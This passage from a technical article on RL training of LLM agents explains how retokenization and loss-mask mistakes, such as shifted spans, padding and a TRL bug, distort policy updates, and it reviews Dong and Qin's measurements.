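A single changed token usually causes both errors, because it is a wrong target at its own position and part of the context for every later token. Yang and colleagues point out that one displaced token changes the conditional probability at every later position. They estimate that a long agent rollout has roughly ten thousand trained positions, so an early change can affect thousands of terms.

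A training system can also create wrong contexts while trying to avoid wrong targets. *Agent Lightning v1.0* gives the formulas. Suppose the policy sampled the response $a_i$ after the prompt $p_i$, but the next prompt contained a re-encoded copy, $\hat a_i$, followed by new material $\Delta_{i+1}$:

$$p_{i+1}=p_i\,\|\,\hat a_i\,\|\,\Delta_{i+1}.$$

To get one continuous training sequence, some systems put the sampled tokens back:

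$$\tilde p_{i+1}=p_i\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,\Delta_{i+1}.$$

The response $a_i$ has its own tokens again. But the policy sampled the next response after $p_{i+1}$, while the trainer scores it after $\tilde p_{i+1}$. As *Agent Lightning v1.0* notes, this makes the update off-policy, meaning that the policy did not generate the data in the context the update assumes.

### An example with invented probabilities

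Take the word HAVING and the small vocabulary from earlier, in which H + AVING re-encodes to HAV + ING. Suppose that after some prompt the policy has these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| Context | Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | HAV | 0.60 |
| Prompt | H | 0.02 |
| Prompt | all other tokens together | 0.38 |
| Prompt, HAV | ING | 0.90 |
| Prompt, H | AVING | 0.30 |

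The canonical sequence HAV + ING has probability 0.54, and H + AVING has probability 0.006. The sampler draws H + AVING, and the rollout has an advantage of +1/2.

A gradient step acts on the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. It raises the target token's score in proportion to $A(1-p)$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to $A\,p$, where $p$ is that token's own probability. For the first token of the word, the two updates are:

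| Score | Trained on H + AVING | Trained on HAV + ING |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| HAV | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| All other tokens together | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The re-encoded update makes H less likely, although the policy sampled H and the rollout succeeded. If the rollout had failed, all the signs would be reversed. The update would then make H slightly more likely and penalize HAV, which the policy did not sample.

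The re-encoded update looks less harmful at the level of text, because it still makes the word HAVING more probable. The correct update makes the word slightly less probable here, since HAV loses more probability than H gains. Over many rollouts, updates from HAV + ING offset this decrease, because the policy samples that sequence ninety times as often as H + AVING. With re-encoding, HAV + ING receives the credit for both sequences, and its share of the recorded rollouts rises from 54% to 54.6%. The average distortion is therefore small when non-canonical sequences are rare, even though the update for an affected rollout can be in the wrong direction.

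Now suppose the next word is FUN, with an invented probability of 0.25 after H + AVING and 0.40 after HAV + ING. The policy sampled FUN, so the target is right, but the trainer raises FUN's score by 0.30 instead of 0.375, and does so after HAV + ING, a context that never occurred in the rollout. LMSYS warns that such probabilities can "diverge dramatically" even when sampler and trainer have identical weights, but gives no measurements.

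### Why the importance ratio can hide the error

It might seem that a wrong token would produce a strange importance ratio. But many trainers compute the ratio's denominator, the "old" probability, themselves, by running the old weights over the training sequence before the first update. If that sequence contains the re-encoded tokens, the first ratio in the example is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{HAV}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{HAV}\mid x)}=\frac{0.60}{0.60}=1,$$

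where $x$ is the prompt. The ratio for ING is also 1. Nothing gets clipped, and the ratios look exactly as they would in a correct run. They then move away from 1 as the weights change, again just as they would in a correct run.

The error becomes visible if the trainer instead uses the probabilities that the sampler stored. At the first position, the stored probability is that of H, 0.02, so the ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30. At the second position, the ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3. With the earlier clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a positive advantage then gives no gradient at either position, while a negative advantage gives a gradient 30 times too large at the first. Using the stored probabilities is still a poor way to handle the error, and it works only for moved boundaries, which keep the two lists the same length.

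### What importance sampling can and cannot repair

Importance sampling is a standard method for learning from data that a different policy generated. In October 2025, the Agent Lightning team wrote in vLLM's article that the off-policy effect of retokenization "cannot be corrected through token-level importance sampling". The article explains only that the effect is "not even at the token level". The mathematics supports the claim for wrong targets, but only partly for wrong contexts.

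Suppose a policy $\mu$ generated the data and the trainer wants an average under another policy $\pi$. For any quantity $g$ that depends on the sampled sequence $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,g(a)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[g(a)].$$

The same sequence $a$ has to appear in the numerator, in the denominator and in $g$, but it doesn't when the target is wrong. The ratio of 30 is the probability of HAV divided by the probability of H, so it isn't an importance weight for either token.

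The correct denominator would be the probability that HAV + ING ends up in the training data, whether the policy sampled it directly or re-encoding produced it. Ignoring the other eight ways to write the word, that is 0.54 + 0.006 = 0.546, which gives the pair a weight of about 0.99. One could in principle correct whole sequences this way, but the denominator has to include every token sequence with the same text, and Dong and Qin cite a proof that this sum is computationally hard in general. The method also works only if every sequence the policy can produce has some chance of appearing in the data. H + AVING never appears because re-encoding always replaces it, so no probability ratio can recover its contribution to the gradient.

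When only the context is wrong, the sampler and trainer still score the same token. If the sampler stored a probability of 0.25 for FUN and the trainer computes 0.40, the trainer can weight that term by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. This weight validly corrects for the choice of FUN, but not for the rollout never having passed through the trainer's version of the context. The correction is unavailable if the trainer has recomputed the old probability after the same wrong context.

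### Different probabilities for identical tokens

Importance sampling has become a common remedy for another problem that looks similar in training curves. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the inference engine vLLM and the training system FSDP can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even with the same model weights. For some tokens one system gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the update is then

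$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{vllm}}}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{fsdp}}(a)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $R$ the reward. One system draws the tokens and the other computes the gradient.

The gap comes from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap for a token $a_t$ in context $s_t$ as

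$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Training-inference mismatch is the gap between the probabilities that the training and inference engines compute for the same token, given the same weights and context. In an example with Qwen3-8B, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that this gap was usually small but sometimes changed which token was most likely.

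Here the importance-sampling formula applies, because both systems scored the same sequence. The trainer multiplies the gradient by the ratio of its own probability to the sampler's, usually with an upper limit $C$:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}},\,C\right).$$

The limit keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the update but adds some bias. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), such corrections sometimes only postponed a collapse. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Killian (2026) proposes a limit that becomes stricter as the policy's confidence in a token rises.

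Both problems can occur in the same run, but a team can measure or correct the numerical one only after the token lists match. *Miles v0.1* (2026) therefore treats matching tokens as a precondition for aligning the two systems' probabilities. When a team fixes both at once, as Yang and colleagues did with their terminal agent, it can't tell how much of the improvement came from each fix.

### How far a changed token moves one update

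Dong and Qin, whose study included the audit described earlier, also measured how changing the tokenization affects an update. They computed two updates from the same partly trained model and the same batch of 8 rollouts. The first used the rollouts' original tokens. For the second, they split some tokens into two that together spell the same text, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The prompts, rewards and advantages were identical, so only the tokenization could make the updates differ.

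Most experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition. Training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each update took four optimizer steps on the same batch, using AdamW. In both versions, the trainer computed the old probabilities on its own token list, so the importance ratios started at 1 and could not reveal the change.

Let $\Delta W$ be the change in the trained weights. The distance between the original and the re-encoded update, relative to their average length, is

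$$c=\frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{canon}}-\Delta W_{\text{re}}\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \Delta W_{\text{canon}}\rVert+\lVert \Delta W_{\text{re}}\rVert\big)}.$$

To judge whether a given distance is large, Dong and Qin also computed an update on a different batch from the same task and measured its distance from the original in the same way. Their main result is the ratio of the two average distances:

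$$R=\frac{\text{mean distance after re-encoding the batch}}{\text{mean distance after replacing the batch}}.$$

If $R$ is 1, re-encoding a batch changes the update as much as replacing all its data would. That is a large change, because updates on two different batches were 1.16 apart on average. On this scale, 0 means the updates are identical, $\sqrt2$ means they are perpendicular and equal in length, and 2 means they are opposite.

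Splitting one random token in each rollout, about one token in 25, gave an $R$ of 0.556. The update thus moved more than half as far as it would have with entirely different rollouts. The effect grew with the share of tokens split, in all four models:

| Model | 3% split | 10% split | About a third split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
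| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

There was no clear trend with model size. Llama had the lowest average throughout, but it was the only model outside the Qwen family, so the results don't show whether its vocabulary or something else was responsible. Qwen2.5-0.5B's values were slightly lower on GSM8K than on addition (0.655 against 0.717, averaged over the same three shares).

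### Early tokens, the optimizer and the choice of weights

With one split per rollout, it mattered which token Dong and Qin split:

| Token split | $R$ for the full update | $R$ for the bare gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.426 |
| Latest possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |

Dong and Qin would have had to split about 2.3 times as many random tokens to match the effect of splitting the earliest token. An early split gives more of the later tokens a wrong context, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the three ways of choosing which token to split still gave different results when they compared cases with the same share of tokens after the first split. Early and late tokens are also different words with different probabilities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position.

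Dong and Qin repeated six conditions with the gradient alone, leaving out AdamW (last column of the table). After a reset, AdamW's first step changes each weight by about the same amount, whether its gradient is large or small, so a small edit that flips the sign of a tiny gradient can cause a full-sized step in the opposite direction. With 3% of the tokens split, $R$ fell from 0.475 to 0.344 without AdamW, so AdamW had exaggerated the effect of rare edits. With a third of the tokens split, AdamW made little difference (0.945 against 0.972).

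Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter reduced the average from 0.764 to 0.511. The choice of objective mattered less. The two updates were a substantial distance apart under all five objectives, including GRPO's clipped objective and others that weight whole sequences. The distance was smallest under an objective with no importance ratio.

### Displacements that point the same way

A large displacement on each batch would matter less if the displacements pointed in random directions, because they would tend to cancel over a training run. Dong and Qin tested this by subtracting the re-encoded update from the original for each batch. They then compared the resulting displacements, $d_i$, across batches from the same checkpoint:

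$$\rho=\frac{\text{mean of }\langle d_i,d_j\rangle\text{ over pairs of different batches}}{\text{mean of }\lVert d_i\rVert^2}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no shared direction on average, and 1 means every batch moves the update in exactly the same way. With 3% of tokens split, $\rho$ was 0.026, which is hard to distinguish from the variation in a control that replaced batches instead of re-encoding them. With a third of tokens split, it was 0.145. Splitting only the earliest possible token in each rollout gave 0.160, almost 15 times the control's value.

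These numbers look small, but they affect how the displacements add up. If $N$ displacements have the same average size $d$, their sum has a squared length of

$$N d^2\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big).$$

The shared part outweighs the random part once $N$ exceeds $1+1/\rho$, which is about 8 batches when a third of the tokens are split and about 40 at the lowest rate. A similar calculation suggests that $R$ would be higher with the larger batches used in real training, because averaging over more rollouts reduces the random differences between batches but not the shared displacement. With one random split per rollout, $R$ would double at about 650 rollouts per batch. Dong and Qin present this as an untested prediction.

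The shared direction was still present after 64 warm-up updates, though weaker (0.092 instead of 0.145 at the highest rate). But it was measured separately at each checkpoint. If the direction changes as the model learns, the displacements could still partly cancel over a full run.

Even the lowest rate of changed tokens in these experiments, 3%, is almost 40 times the highest rate that re-encoding produced in the audit, 0.08%. The experiments also split tokens, whereas most real changes merged them. Dong and Qin tried to test merges too, but found so few places to make them that they could only check that the effect per changed token was of a similar order of magnitude. An $R$ of 0.556 therefore describes how sensitive an update is to a changed token and doesn't estimate the damage in an ordinary training run.

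### Why reweighting fails in a two-character model

Since all five objectives left a gap, Dong and Qin asked whether some other weighting could make the two updates agree. They proved that no weighting can do so in a small model with four possible strings: aa, ab, ba and bb. One tokenizer has a single token for each string, and the other has one token for each character. Both policies start with the same probability for every string, and the sampled string is ab.

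The whole-string policy has one list of scores, which the softmax turns into four probabilities. A gradient step with weight $\lambda$ raises the score of ab and lowers the scores of the other three strings in proportion to their probabilities. If ba and bb have different probabilities, their scores fall by different amounts, so the ratio between them changes:

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\big(\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\big).$$

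With invented probabilities of 0.3 for ba and 0.1 for bb and a weight of 1, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.46.

The single-character policy has three lists of scores: one for the first character, one for the second character after a, and one for the second character after b. Training on ab changes only the first two lists. The ratio of ba to bb depends only on the third, so it stays at 3 whatever weights the trainer applies.

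The two policies can therefore agree only if $\lambda$ is zero, which leaves the whole-string policy unchanged. The single-character policy must then stay unchanged too, so its weights must also be zero. This holds however the trainer computes the weights, including with length normalization, importance ratios or clipping.

The exception is when ba and bb are equally likely. The formula then gives zero for any $\lambda$, and nonzero updates can match. But a general weighting rule can't rely on this coincidence.

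The proof strengthens Agent Lightning's claim, but it has two limits. It uses a separate table of scores for each context, whereas a neural network's weights are shared across contexts. It also covers the update from a single sampled string, but importance sampling is only guaranteed to be correct on average over many samples. A more direct objection to relying on that average is that re-encoded data never contains non-canonical sequences.

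### A pre-registered training test

Dong and Qin ran a training comparison to test whether the changed updates lead to a worse model, and they preregistered its design and analysis. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K problems in 18 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same 768 rollouts in the same order for 300 updates. One run used the sampled tokens, and the other used a version in which a tenth of the tokens were split. They tested each model on 200 new problems.

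The run trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. If neither version had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.031. But the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and some of the losses were large enough to leave it uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

The result is more definite under the registered plan, which excluded any pair in which the run on the sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. This removed two pairs and raised the average gain to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6, so re-encoding reduces accuracy under the registered criteria.

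Dong and Qin nevertheless lead with the result for all 18 pairs, because the exclusion rule is biased. The gain in each pair is the accuracy with the sampled tokens minus the accuracy with the split tokens. The rule may exclude a pair when a bad run with the sampled tokens lowers the gain, but not when an equally bad run with the split tokens raises it. The rule would therefore favour the sampled tokens even if tokenization had no effect, and the split tokens had given higher accuracy in both excluded pairs. The analysis of all pairs is more trustworthy, although it departs from the registered plan.

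Random variation between runs was also large. In 16 control pairs where both runs used the original tokens and differed only in data order, the difference in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Dong and Qin chose the number of pairs to detect a five-point gap, so the test could easily miss a gap of one or two points.

The design also omits a feedback loop present in normal reinforcement learning, where the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts, so an error in one update can affect the data for the next. Here, all the rollouts came from the initial model. On the other hand, the share of changed tokens was 125 times the highest in the audit.

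A larger set of earlier runs also favored training on the sampled tokens, but it is weaker evidence because Dong and Qin had not planned it as a comparison. Of 112 pairs, the run trained on sampled tokens finished ahead in 82, the run trained on re-encoded tokens finished ahead in 25, and 5 were tied. The advantage was greatest when many tokens changed. In addition runs with at least 20% of tokens split, training on the sampled tokens did better in 15 of 16 pairs. In multiplication runs with less than 5% split, it did better in 16 of 30, with an average gain of 0.8 points.

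### Text-based and token-based training on Qwen3-4B

*AT2PO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, gives the most direct report of a collapse. Zong, Chen and colleagues compared their own method with Tree-GRPO, an earlier algorithm that branches rollouts into a tree, by running Tree-GRPO's published code. With models based on Qwen3, training was unstable "across multiple runs" and often collapsed completely early on.

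Zong and colleagues attributed this mainly to retokenization. The code decoded each response to text, added the search results as text and encoded the whole sequence again before the update. They changed it to keep the sampled token IDs, then compared the two versions by training Qwen3-4B on questions that require several searches. With the sampled tokens, the gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) and the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over tokens) stayed steady, and the run did not collapse.

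This is better evidence than a general warning because it compares the same model and task before and after the change. But the paper does not report how many runs each version had or how the two versions compared in accuracy. Ordinary runs vary so much that a single pair of curves could be misleading.

The change may also have removed an error in the loss mask. Re-encoding a whole conversation discards the record of which tokens came from the model, as Hugging Face points out, so the program must work out the mask again. Keeping the sampled tokens avoids that step. It is also puzzling that the collapses occurred with Qwen3, since the Qwen3 models in Dong and Qin's audit produced far fewer mismatches than Qwen2.5-0.5B. The search agent's rollouts were longer and included tool output, so its mismatch rate may have been higher, but the paper doesn't report one.

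### How strong the case for instability is

Developers often describe the consequences in stronger terms. According to Hugging Face, the loss occasionally spikes and the gradient signal becomes "completely unreliable". LMSYS warns of erratic updates that threaten training stability. vLLM's article says that drift leads to instability, "possibly" through off-policy updates. *ProRL Agent* (2026) cites that article when it warns of "unintended off-policy discrepancies". These accounts explain how harm could arise, but none includes a controlled comparison.

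Instability alone is weak evidence for retokenization, because numerical mismatch can produce the same symptoms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four failed attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools over several turns. Training went well at first, then the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. Standard fixes didn't help, and they attributed the failures to the gap between the inference and training systems. A team that sees such a collapse has to compare the token lists before blaming retokenization.

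Dong and Qin's results suggest that "completely unreliable" is too strong for changes that preserve the text. Even with a tenth of the tokens split, most of the learning signal remained, and the average loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Their results are still a reason to take the error seriously, because a single changed token can change an update substantially, and these changes don't simply average out.

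There is much less evidence about changes to the text itself. A template that deletes the reasoning from 39 earlier turns alters the context far more than a split token does, and Dong and Qin didn't measure such cases. The collapse that Zong and colleagues reported shows that something in a text-based pipeline can ruin a run. Identifying the cause would take repeated runs of both pipelines with the same loss mask and a count of the tokens that changed.

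## How loss masks are built and how they go wrong

The correct loss mask for the calculator rollout has 24 ones and 55 zeros, but the token numbers don't show where each token came from, so the training program needs another way to find out. It can search the finished conversation for the markers around each message, or render the conversation with and without a message and take the difference. It can also record the source of each segment as it arrives. If the rendered call has the same tokens as the sampled one, these methods give the following masks:

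| Segment | Tokens | Marker search | Difference, as in verl's example | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call, with end-of-turn marker | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool's reply, opening of next message | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer, with end-of-turn marker | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final newline | 1 | 0 | 1 | absent |

The last row exists only in a conversation rendered after the rollout, because the template puts a newline after the final message too.

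### Searching for role markers

In Qwen2.5's format, an assistant message opens with three tokens: the control token that starts every message (151644), the word "assistant" (77091) and a newline (198). The program renders the finished list of messages, finds each of these openings, and sets the mask to one from the next token through the next end-of-turn marker. In the calculator rollout, the openings end at positions 36 and 76, so the mask is one at positions 37 to 57 and 77 to 79.

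Templates mark roles differently, so this method needs a small parser for each model family, as Hugging Face notes. Its Transformers library can avoid the search if a template encloses the assistant's text in special tags, because the tokenizer can then return the mask itself. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, a developer's account of rewriting verl's masking code, calls this the most elegant option but rejects it because very few models had such templates. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also notes that most templates lack the tags, so TRL, the company's library for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, includes modified templates for common model families.

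### Rendering with and without a message

verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a method that works with any template, as long as adding a message leaves the earlier text unchanged. To find the tokens of an assistant message, the program renders everything before it, including the opening of the assistant's turn. It then renders the conversation again with the message included, and encodes only the extra text.

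The extra text is 22 tokens long for the calculator call and 4 for the answer, each including a newline from the template. The example code in verl's documentation gives ones to the newlines too, which makes 26 ones instead of 24. It also adds a one for every token in the list so far, instead of only for the new tokens, so run as written it would produce 48 ones for these 26 tokens. That second error would be easy to notice because the mask and the token list would have different lengths, but the extra newlines cause no such mismatch.

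This method fails for reasoning models whose templates delete old reasoning. The program finds the new text by skipping as many characters as the earlier rendering had, so it skips too far once that reasoning is gone. The developer of verl's masking code first tried replacing such templates with versions that keep the reasoning, but found no reliable way to detect which models needed a replacement. Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B have the same model type in their configuration files, though only QwQ's template deletes reasoning. Comparing hashes of the templates failed on trivial formatting changes, and model names were unreliable because users change them.

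The eventual solution was to render each new message after a fixed conversation of one system message and one user message. The templates the developer tested changed earlier content only by adding a default system message if there was none or by removing reasoning from assistant messages. The fixed conversation already has a system message and no assistant messages, so neither change can occur in it.

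Encoding messages in pieces can still give the wrong number of tokens. An earlier version of verl built tool replies from separately encoded parts. In one example, where the tool's text began and ended with a newline, the parts had 22 tokens, but the same text encoded as a whole had 20 because the tokenizer merged neighbouring newlines. A mask built from the lengths of the parts would be two entries too long for the text encoded as a whole, and every entry after the first merge would be out of place.

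### Recording the mask as tokens arrive

A program that has the sampled token IDs can extend the token list and the mask together. It starts with the prompt's 36 tokens and 36 zeros. When the sampler returns the tool call, the program adds the call's 21 tokens and 21 ones. It then adds the newline, the tool's reply and the opening of the next message with 19 zeros, and finally the answer with 3 ones. Hugging Face recommends this approach. verl's newer agent loop also returns a recorded mask, but it covers only the tokens after the prompt, so here it would have 43 entries.

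Recording shows where each token came from, but the program can still add the wrong text. *[rollout] fix* (2025) removed code from verl that had added the same tool response twice in some rollouts. verl also warns that the code for joining messages may not match the model's template. The sequence may then lack the newline after an end-of-turn marker without causing a runtime error. The mask would be correct, but the policy would train on a format that its template never produces.

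The renderers library from Prime Intellect stores more than a zero or one for each token. When it renders a conversation, it also returns an index that gives the number of the message each token belongs to, or −1 for scaffolding such as role markers. Numbering the messages from 0, the calculator conversation looks like this:

| Tokens | Message index | Loss mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System text | 0 | 0 |
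| Question | 1 | 0 |
| Call, with end-of-turn marker | 2 | 1 |
| Calculator's "4" | 3 | 0 |
| Answer, with end-of-turn marker | 4 | 1 |
| Role markers and openings | −1 | 0 |

The program makes the mask by looking up the role of each numbered message. It renders the conversation only once, whereas the difference method renders it again for every turn. The index also lets a team train on only some assistant messages. In *renderers 0.2.0*, a later release, a developer can mark each message with a 0 or 1 and keep the unselected messages as context.

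### A span shifted by one

A language model's output at one position is its prediction for the next, so the probability of token 77 comes from the output at position 76. The program therefore has to drop the mask's first entry before multiplying it by the list of log-probabilities. If it drops the last entry instead, each prediction gets the mask of the token before the one it predicts. Around the calculator answer, the result is:

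| Output at position | Token it predicts | Correct mask | Shifted mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | newline after "assistant" | 0 | 0 |
| 76 | "4" | 1 | 0 |
| 77 | full stop | 1 | 1 |
| 78 | end-of-turn marker | 1 | 1 |

The loss now excludes the answer itself and includes the punctuation. In the tool call, it excludes the opening marker, the token where the policy chose to use the tool, and includes the newline that the template added at the end. The number of trained tokens falls only from 24 to 23, so counting the ones in the mask would barely reveal the error.

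### Template text trained as if sampled

The newline in verl's example code is one case of template text entering the loss. The three tokens that open an assistant message can enter it too. verl prevents this with a setting that includes the opening in the earlier rendering, so that it isn't part of the difference. Without that setting, the answer's tokens would have this mask:

| Token | Correct mask | verl's example | Opening not excluded |
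| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-of-message marker | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "assistant" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Newline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "4" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over the whole rollout, the last column would have 32 ones, 8 of them for tokens the policy never sampled. These extra tokens probably contribute little gradient, since a model trained on the template can predict them almost perfectly. But if the trainer divides the summed loss by the number of trained tokens, including them lowers the weight of each sampled token by a quarter, from 1/24 to 1/32.

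A much larger error comes from applying a single-turn mask to a rollout with tools. The documentation for PyTorch's TorchRL library recommends a setting that trains on the whole response after the prompt for single-turn conversations. A separate setting, for multi-turn conversations, trains only on the assistant's tokens. If the single-turn setting treated everything after the calculator prompt as the response, the mask would have 43 ones, 19 of them on tokens from the template and the tool.

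### End-of-turn tokens left out

The opposite error is to ignore tokens the policy did sample. The end-of-turn marker is the easiest one to lose, because it looks like part of the template:

| Token | Correct mask | Marker left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "4" | 1 | 1 |
| Full stop | 1 | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 0 |
| Newline | 0 | 0 |

A marker search leaves the closing marker out of the loss mask if it ends each span just before the marker. A message index leaves it out if the library counts the marker as scaffolding. To avoid this, *renderers 0.2.0* assigns sampled closing markers to the assistant's message, so the policy gets credit for the decision to stop.

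Padding can cause the same error. Sequences in a batch must have equal length, so trainers fill the shorter ones with a padding token. If a tokenizer has none, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token instead. Code that sets the mask to zero at every padding token would then also mask the real end-of-sequence token in every answer. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, which implements TRL's GRPO trainer, avoids this by using each sequence's length to mark the padding.

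However, an end-of-turn marker shouldn't always have a mask value of one. If a turn hits the length limit before the policy samples a marker, Prime Intellect's library may add a marker with a mask value of zero. The policy can also sample a marker that doesn't match the next message. For example, GLM-4.7 ends its turn with the marker that opens the next message. If the harness then sends a message with a different role, Miles replaces the marker and masks the replacement, according to LMSYS. A sampled marker and an added one are identical in the rendered conversation, so distinguishing them requires a record made during the rollout.

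### Role markers inside a tool's output

Suppose an agent opens a file that explains Qwen's chat format, with an example conversation in it. The file contains the text of the markers that open and close an assistant message, and a text search mistakes the example for a real turn:

| Text in the file | Correct mask | Text search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Here is an example:" | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens an assistant message | 0 | 0 |
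| "Paris is the capital of France." | 0 | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0 | 1 |

The update then rewards or penalizes the policy for a sentence it did not write. Prime Intellect recommends parsing responses by token ID instead of text, because a marker's name inside a message should become several ordinary tokens instead of the single control token. Loss masks should be built from token IDs for the same reason.

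But this protection depends on how the program encodes the message. If a tool's output contains a marker's name and the program encodes it as the control token, as happened to some of Llama's text in the audit described earlier, a search by token number will find a false assistant turn too. The recorded mask isn't affected, because the program assigns zeros to the tool's whole segment without examining its content.

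### Padding and several GPUs

A correct mask can also end up next to the wrong tokens when the trainer arranges a batch. TRL pads prompts on the left and completions on the right, so each mask needs padding on the same side as its tokens. The following example shows a three-token answer with two padding tokens on its left and a mask with the padding on its right:

| Token | Correct mask | Mask padded on the wrong side |
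| --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | 0 | 1 |
| Padding | 0 | 1 |
| "4" | 1 | 1 |
| Full stop | 1 | 0 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 0 |

Both masks have five entries and three ones, so neither the length nor the count gives the error away.

Long rollouts bring another rearrangement, because a trainer may split each sequence across several GPUs. In a zigzag split, each GPU receives one piece from near the start and one from near the end. This evens out the work, since later tokens have more context to process. If the program reorders the tokens but simply cuts the mask in half, the two no longer match. Take eight tokens on two GPUs, where a tool supplied tokens 3 to 6 and the policy sampled the rest:

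| | GPU A | GPU B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Correct mask | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mask cut in half | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The trainer ignores tokens 7 and 8, which the policy sampled, and trains on tokens 5 and 6, which came from the tool.

Taosheng-ty proposed a change to slime, another training framework, that avoids this case. The trainer would compute probabilities only where the mask is one. In Taosheng-ty's workload, tool results made up about 97% of the response tokens, so the number of positions could fall from 4,096 to about 120. The change takes effect only when the trainer doesn't split sequences across GPUs, because matching the mask to a zigzag split needs additional offsets. The proposal doesn't report a failed run, but this precaution shows how a routine optimization can depend on the mask's alignment.

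### How TRL's mask came apart from its tokens

A bug in TRL shows how retokenization can turn into a mask error. In October 2025, qgallouedec (2025), a Hugging Face developer, proposed adding tool calls to the library's GRPO trainer. After each call, the code decoded the sampled tokens, added the call and the tool's reply to the list of messages, and encoded the whole conversation again. To extend the mask, it calculated how many tokens the tool and the template had added:

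$$n_{\text{added}}=n_{\text{re-encoded conversation}}-n_{\text{prompt}}-n_{\text{sampled call}}.$$

In the calculator rollout this is 76 − 36 − 21 = 19, which is correct. But the formula subtracts the length of the sampled call from a conversation that contains the re-encoded call. If those lengths differ, the boundary in the mask moves:

| Re-encoded call | Ones for the call | Zeros after it | Error |
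| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 tokens | 21 | 19 | none in the mask |
| 20 tokens, after a merge | 21 | 18 | newline after the call gets a one |
| 22 tokens, after a split | 21 | 20 | end-of-turn marker gets a zero |

The original code marked tool tokens with ones and policy tokens with zeros. The table shows the resulting loss mask. A merge therefore includes an environment token in the loss, and a split leaves out a sampled token. In each row, the mask is still as long as the token list because the formula adjusts the length of the tool's segment to make up the difference. The code produced no error message in these cases.

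A larger change could produce a visible failure. Suppose the sampled turn had 71 tokens, and parsing and re-encoding reduced it to 21. The formula would give 76 − 36 − 71 = −31 added tokens. In Python, repeating a list a negative number of times gives an empty list, so the mask would get 71 ones for the turn, no zeros for the tool, and 3 ones for the answer. It would have 74 entries for only 43 tokens after the prompt. Issue 5144, a bug report, described this symptom, a tool mask longer than the completion after retokenization. Issue 5224 described the underlying retokenization bug.

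Hugging Face fixed both in a series of changes in March 2026. TRL had three ways to generate text, and they did not share a tokenization step. On 10 March, the project merged *[GRPO/RLOO] Unify tokenization across all generation backends in _generate_single_turn* (2026), which made TRL encode each prompt once and pass the same token IDs to all three. On 19 March, qgallouedec (2026), in *[GRPO] Fix re-tokenization bug in tool-calling loop by concatenating token IDs*, made the main fix, which joins the prompt's tokens, the sampled tokens and the newly encoded tool reply instead of encoding the policy's turn again. The mask formula is unchanged, but its result is now correct because the sampled call keeps its original length in the conversation.

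The original code also had a masking error in one version of the loss, which divides by the total number of completion tokens. During review, another developer asked whether that total included the tool's tokens, and qgallouedec replied that it did and shouldn't. The trainer would have left those tokens out of the sum but counted them in the divisor. In a workload like the one reported for slime, that would make each sampled token's weight more than 30 times too small. The later code counts only the policy's tokens, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation page states that the logged completion lengths leave out tool tokens too.

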